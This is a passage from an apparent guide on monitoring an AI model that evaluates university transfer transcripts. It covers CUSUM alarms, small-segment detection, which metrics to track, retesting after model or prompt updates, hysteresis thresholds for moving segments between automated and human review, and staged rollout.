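For rates of 2.5% and 6%, an error adds 0.875 and a correct decision subtracts 0.037. With an alarm limit of 3, the chart would signal after four errors in 17 consecutive audits, or five in 42. The table compares the two methods at the same frequency of false alarms. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.

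| Monthly rule | Average time between false alarms | Months to detect a rise to 6% | Months with CUSUM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 or more errors | 20 months | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 6 or more errors | 5.5 years | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 7 or more errors | 21 years | 4.9 | 3.2 |

The advantage of CUSUM grows as false alarms become less acceptable. In *Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative*, Inadomi, Singh and colleagues (2020) found a much larger difference when they simulated a urology practice with 26 relevant patients a quarter and allowed only a 10% chance of a false alarm in five years. When the rate of unnecessary bone scans rose from 5.9% to 11.4%, a chart that judged each quarter separately took an average of 23.0 quarters to signal the rise, compared with 6.7 for a CUSUM that updated after every patient and 5.5 for an *exponentially weighted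 moving average*, which gives recent quarters more weight.

The researchers preferred the moving average partly because doctors could read it as a rate, whereas a CUSUM score has no obvious meaning. A registry might make the same choice.

The university could also keep the simple monthly rule and, after each alarm, check another 160 of that month's transcripts, acting only if at least eight were wrong. This second sample would confirm a real rise to 6% about 75% of the time and wrongly confirm a false alarm about 5% of the time. With both steps, the university would respond to a false alarm about once in 34 years and would confirm a real rise within about two and a half months on average. The second sample would cost $2,880, which the university would pay only after an alarm.

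### Small segments

An overall alarm can miss a serious problem in a small segment. deVadoss gives the condition for this. If most transcripts have an error rate of p₀, one segment has a higher rate of p, and the overall limit is τ, the overall rate stays within the limit as long as the segment's share of transcripts is below:

(τ − p₀) ÷ (p − p₀)

If the overall error limit is 5%, and the error rate is 2% for most transcripts and 18% for one segment, that segment can make up almost 19% of the total before the overall rate exceeds the limit. The university could put all 300 of its trimester transcripts on the automated path, where they would make up about 3% of the total, and stay well within the limit.

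Separate alarms for each segment would be based on few audits. About 14 of the 80 monthly audits would be of quarter-system transcripts. If that segment's error rate rose from 5% to 15%, an alarm set at three or more errors would go off in only 35% of months. Combining three months gives 42 audits, and an alarm set at five or more errors would detect the rise 78% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 6%. However, staff might wait three months for the result. Pinterest similarly combines several days of data for its rarest categories.

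The university can also combine segments that are likely to fail for the same reason, such as all scans or all transcripts with one vendor's layout. This works well for detecting a fault the segments share, but it can hide one that affects a single country. Auditing extra cases from a small segment avoids that problem, provided the university reweights the results.

Colleges should not rely entirely on a vendor's audit or another college's. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) studies patients for whom similarly accurate medical models give different predictions. Its measure of this problem varied from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, so it recommends repeating the audit at each site. When an audit flags a subgroup, the options the paper gives are to collect more data, adjust the estimates temporarily, or restrict use of the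 model.

### What to track in each segment

An error rate alone does not tell a college whether its routing works. The table lists the main measures and what each can hide.

| Measure | What it can hide |
|---|---|
| Error rate from random audits | Errors can become more serious without becoming more common |
| Serious errors | They are rare, and none in 960 audits still allows about 32 a year on the automated path |
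| Misrouting | Audits of decisions seldom include misrouted transcripts, so staff also have to check the table of institutions |
| Override rate (how often reviewers change the model's answer) | A low rate can mean an accurate model or inattentive reviewers |
| Waiting time | An average for finished transcripts leaves out those still waiting |
| Appeals | Students seldom object to extra credit or to errors they have not noticed |
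| Coverage | It can rise because the model improved or because someone lowered a threshold |

The override rate is particularly easy to misread because it can stay the same while results get worse. In the earlier example of international transcripts, reviewers would change about 17% of the model's answers. If the model's error rate rose from 22% to 30% and tired reviewers caught only 51% of the errors instead of 70%, the override rate would still be about 17%, but the error rate after review would almost double, from 8.2% to 16%.

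Coverage has a similar weakness. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, points out that the share of cases sent to people does not show what happens to those cases. A college might reach its coverage target while its human reviewers make more mistakes than before.

Counting only the model's errors creates the opposite bias. deVadoss shows that this count always favours withdrawing the system, whatever the human alternative costs. Moving all quarter-system transcripts to the human queue would remove 90 illustrative model errors from the count, but reviewers would make 72 of their own at a cost of $43,200 a year. The university should therefore report errors from both paths alongside the cost of review and delay.

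### When to test again

A college should retest when it gets a new model version, changes its prompt, receives transcripts from a new institution, or learns that an institution has changed its calendar. A new model version or prompt can affect every segment, while the other changes mainly affect transcripts from one institution.

An update that improves the overall result can still worsen results for some groups of cases. *CASPER* compared versions of an AI agent that repairs software faults, using 500 test cases divided into small groups.

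| Change | Success before | Success after | Groups that got worse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Another model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| A model from a different family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Most groups had fewer than 20 cases, and one extra failure was enough to count a group as worse, so chance probably explains some of these results. Even so, a college that looked only at the overall figure after the second prompt change would have had no reason to suspect a problem in any group.

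CASPER also ranks groups by how likely they are to have got worse, to help choose which to retest first. It runs one to four cases from each group on the new version and compares the agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour. The ranking beat a random order by 8% to 49% on a measure of how early the affected groups appear in the list, and running more cases per group generally improved the result.

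A college with a few segments probably does not need this ranking. It can keep the transcripts and reference answers from its original sample and test every segment, because running a model on stored transcripts takes little compute. Since both versions evaluate the same transcripts, staff should count the decisions that changed. Suppose a new version fixed 3 errors among 150 quarter-system transcripts but introduced 12 new ones, raising the total from 8 errors to 17. If the two versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 3.5% of the time.

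Vendors can also change a model without the college's knowledge. Inagaki gives this as a reason to keep evaluating after launch, and Pinterest keeps the model version fixed where it can. A college could ask in its contract for notice of model changes and run the same small set of stored transcripts through the model every week. If more answers than usual differed from the previous week's, staff could ask the vendor what had changed.

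Tests on stored transcripts cannot detect changes in incoming ones. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) therefore proposes separate tests for a shift in the inputs and for a loss of performance. Only the performance test needs correct answers, which are often late or expensive. About 19% of the example university's transcripts are scans. If that share rose to 25% in a month with 1,000 transcripts, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, and staff could start checking scans before any audit results arrived. A shift in the inputs may be harmless, though, so staff would still need to investigate whether errors had increased.

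After staff add a new institution to the table, they should check the model's first few decisions on that institution's transcripts. This can reveal a fault that affects every transcript, such as a wrong multiplier. It cannot show that the model is generally accurate, because even ten correct evaluations would be compatible with an error rate of up to 26%.

When an institution changes its calendar, staff should update the table and test transcripts from before the change, after it and across it.

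### Moving a segment between the paths

The break-even error rate at the example university is 12%. A simple rule would automate a segment when its measured error rate was at or below 12% and return it to human review when the rate was higher. But if a segment's true rate were 12%, random variation would make it change paths after about half of all tests of 100 transcripts. Staff would have to keep changing their plans even though the model's accuracy had not changed.

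Separate thresholds prevent most of this switching:

- Move a segment to the automated path if the model gets no more than 11 of 150 fresh transcripts wrong (7.3%).
- Return it to the human queue if at least 13 of its last 100 audited transcripts are wrong (13%).
- Otherwise, leave it where it is.

A segment with a true error rate of 12% would pass the first test only 4.5% of the time. Fixing the multiplier problem would bring the illustrative error rate for trimester transcripts down to 4.7%, and they would then pass about 95% of the time. Once automated, they would fail the second test about once in a thousand times if the error rate stayed there, and about 93% of the time if it returned to 18%.

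The first test is strict because a good result in a small sample can be luck. Even with no errors in 100 transcripts, the true error rate could be about 3%, which would mean roughly 250 wrong decisions a year in the domestic semester segment.

Staff already decide the transcripts in the human queue, so the university can compare their decisions with the model's stored answers. An adjudicator should settle the disagreements, as in the silent run before launch. Staff and the model would disagree on about 12 in 150 transcripts even for the repaired trimester transcripts, so counting every disagreement as a model error would often fail a segment that should pass.

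Repeating the test until a segment passes raises the chance of a wrong pass, just as testing many segments raises the chance of a false alarm. deVadoss considers halving the allowed chance of a wrong pass with each attempt, from 2.5% on the first to 1.25% on the second and so on. To show that a segment's error rate is below 5%, the university would then need 72 error-free transcripts on the first attempt and 126 on the fifth. Alpha-investing, the method described earlier for testing many segments, is less restrictive but gives a weaker guarantee. With either method, each attempt needs fresh transcripts and should follow a real change to the system.

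Recidiviz, the prison-software nonprofit, moves its tools through gradual stages instead of switching them on all at once. Inagaki gives these stages for a tool that transcribes and summarises meetings:

| Stage | Users | Human review | Meetings a week |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 1 | One or two, with Recidiviz staff present | Every output within two working days | 20 |
| 2 | Up to 5 | Every output, with automated grading alongside | 50 |
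| 3 | Up to 10 | 10% of outputs, including all that the grader flags | 200 |
| 4 | Up to 20 | A random sample, with automated grading of everything | No limit |

The limits on error rates become stricter at each stage, and a sustained rise in errors returns the tool to the previous stage. Inagaki does not say how large the rise must be or how long it must last. A college could define a sustained rise in advance as an alarm that a second sample confirms.

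The same approach would suit trimester transcripts after the repair. In the first stage, the model would decide up to 20 a week and staff would check each decision before the student received it. If the repair had failed and the error rate were still 18%, staff would need to catch only about four wrong decisions a week. Later they could check a third of the transcripts, and eventually use the same audit rate as for other segments. At 300 transcripts a year, checking a third would take a year to produce the 100 audits the return rule requires, so the university should use a CUSUM for this segment in the meantime.

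Some problems need action before there are enough audits for a statistical test. If staff find that the model is using the wrong multiplier for a college, they should send that college's transcripts to the human queue at once and recheck the model's past decisions for that college.

If the errors began with an update, restoring the previous model version may be better than moving a whole segment to human review. Returning all quarter-system transcripts to staff in the ten peak weeks would raise the queue's arrivals from 108 to 216 a week, and one reviewer can handle only 72. The university should therefore keep the previous version available and, before each busy season, test that it can switch back.
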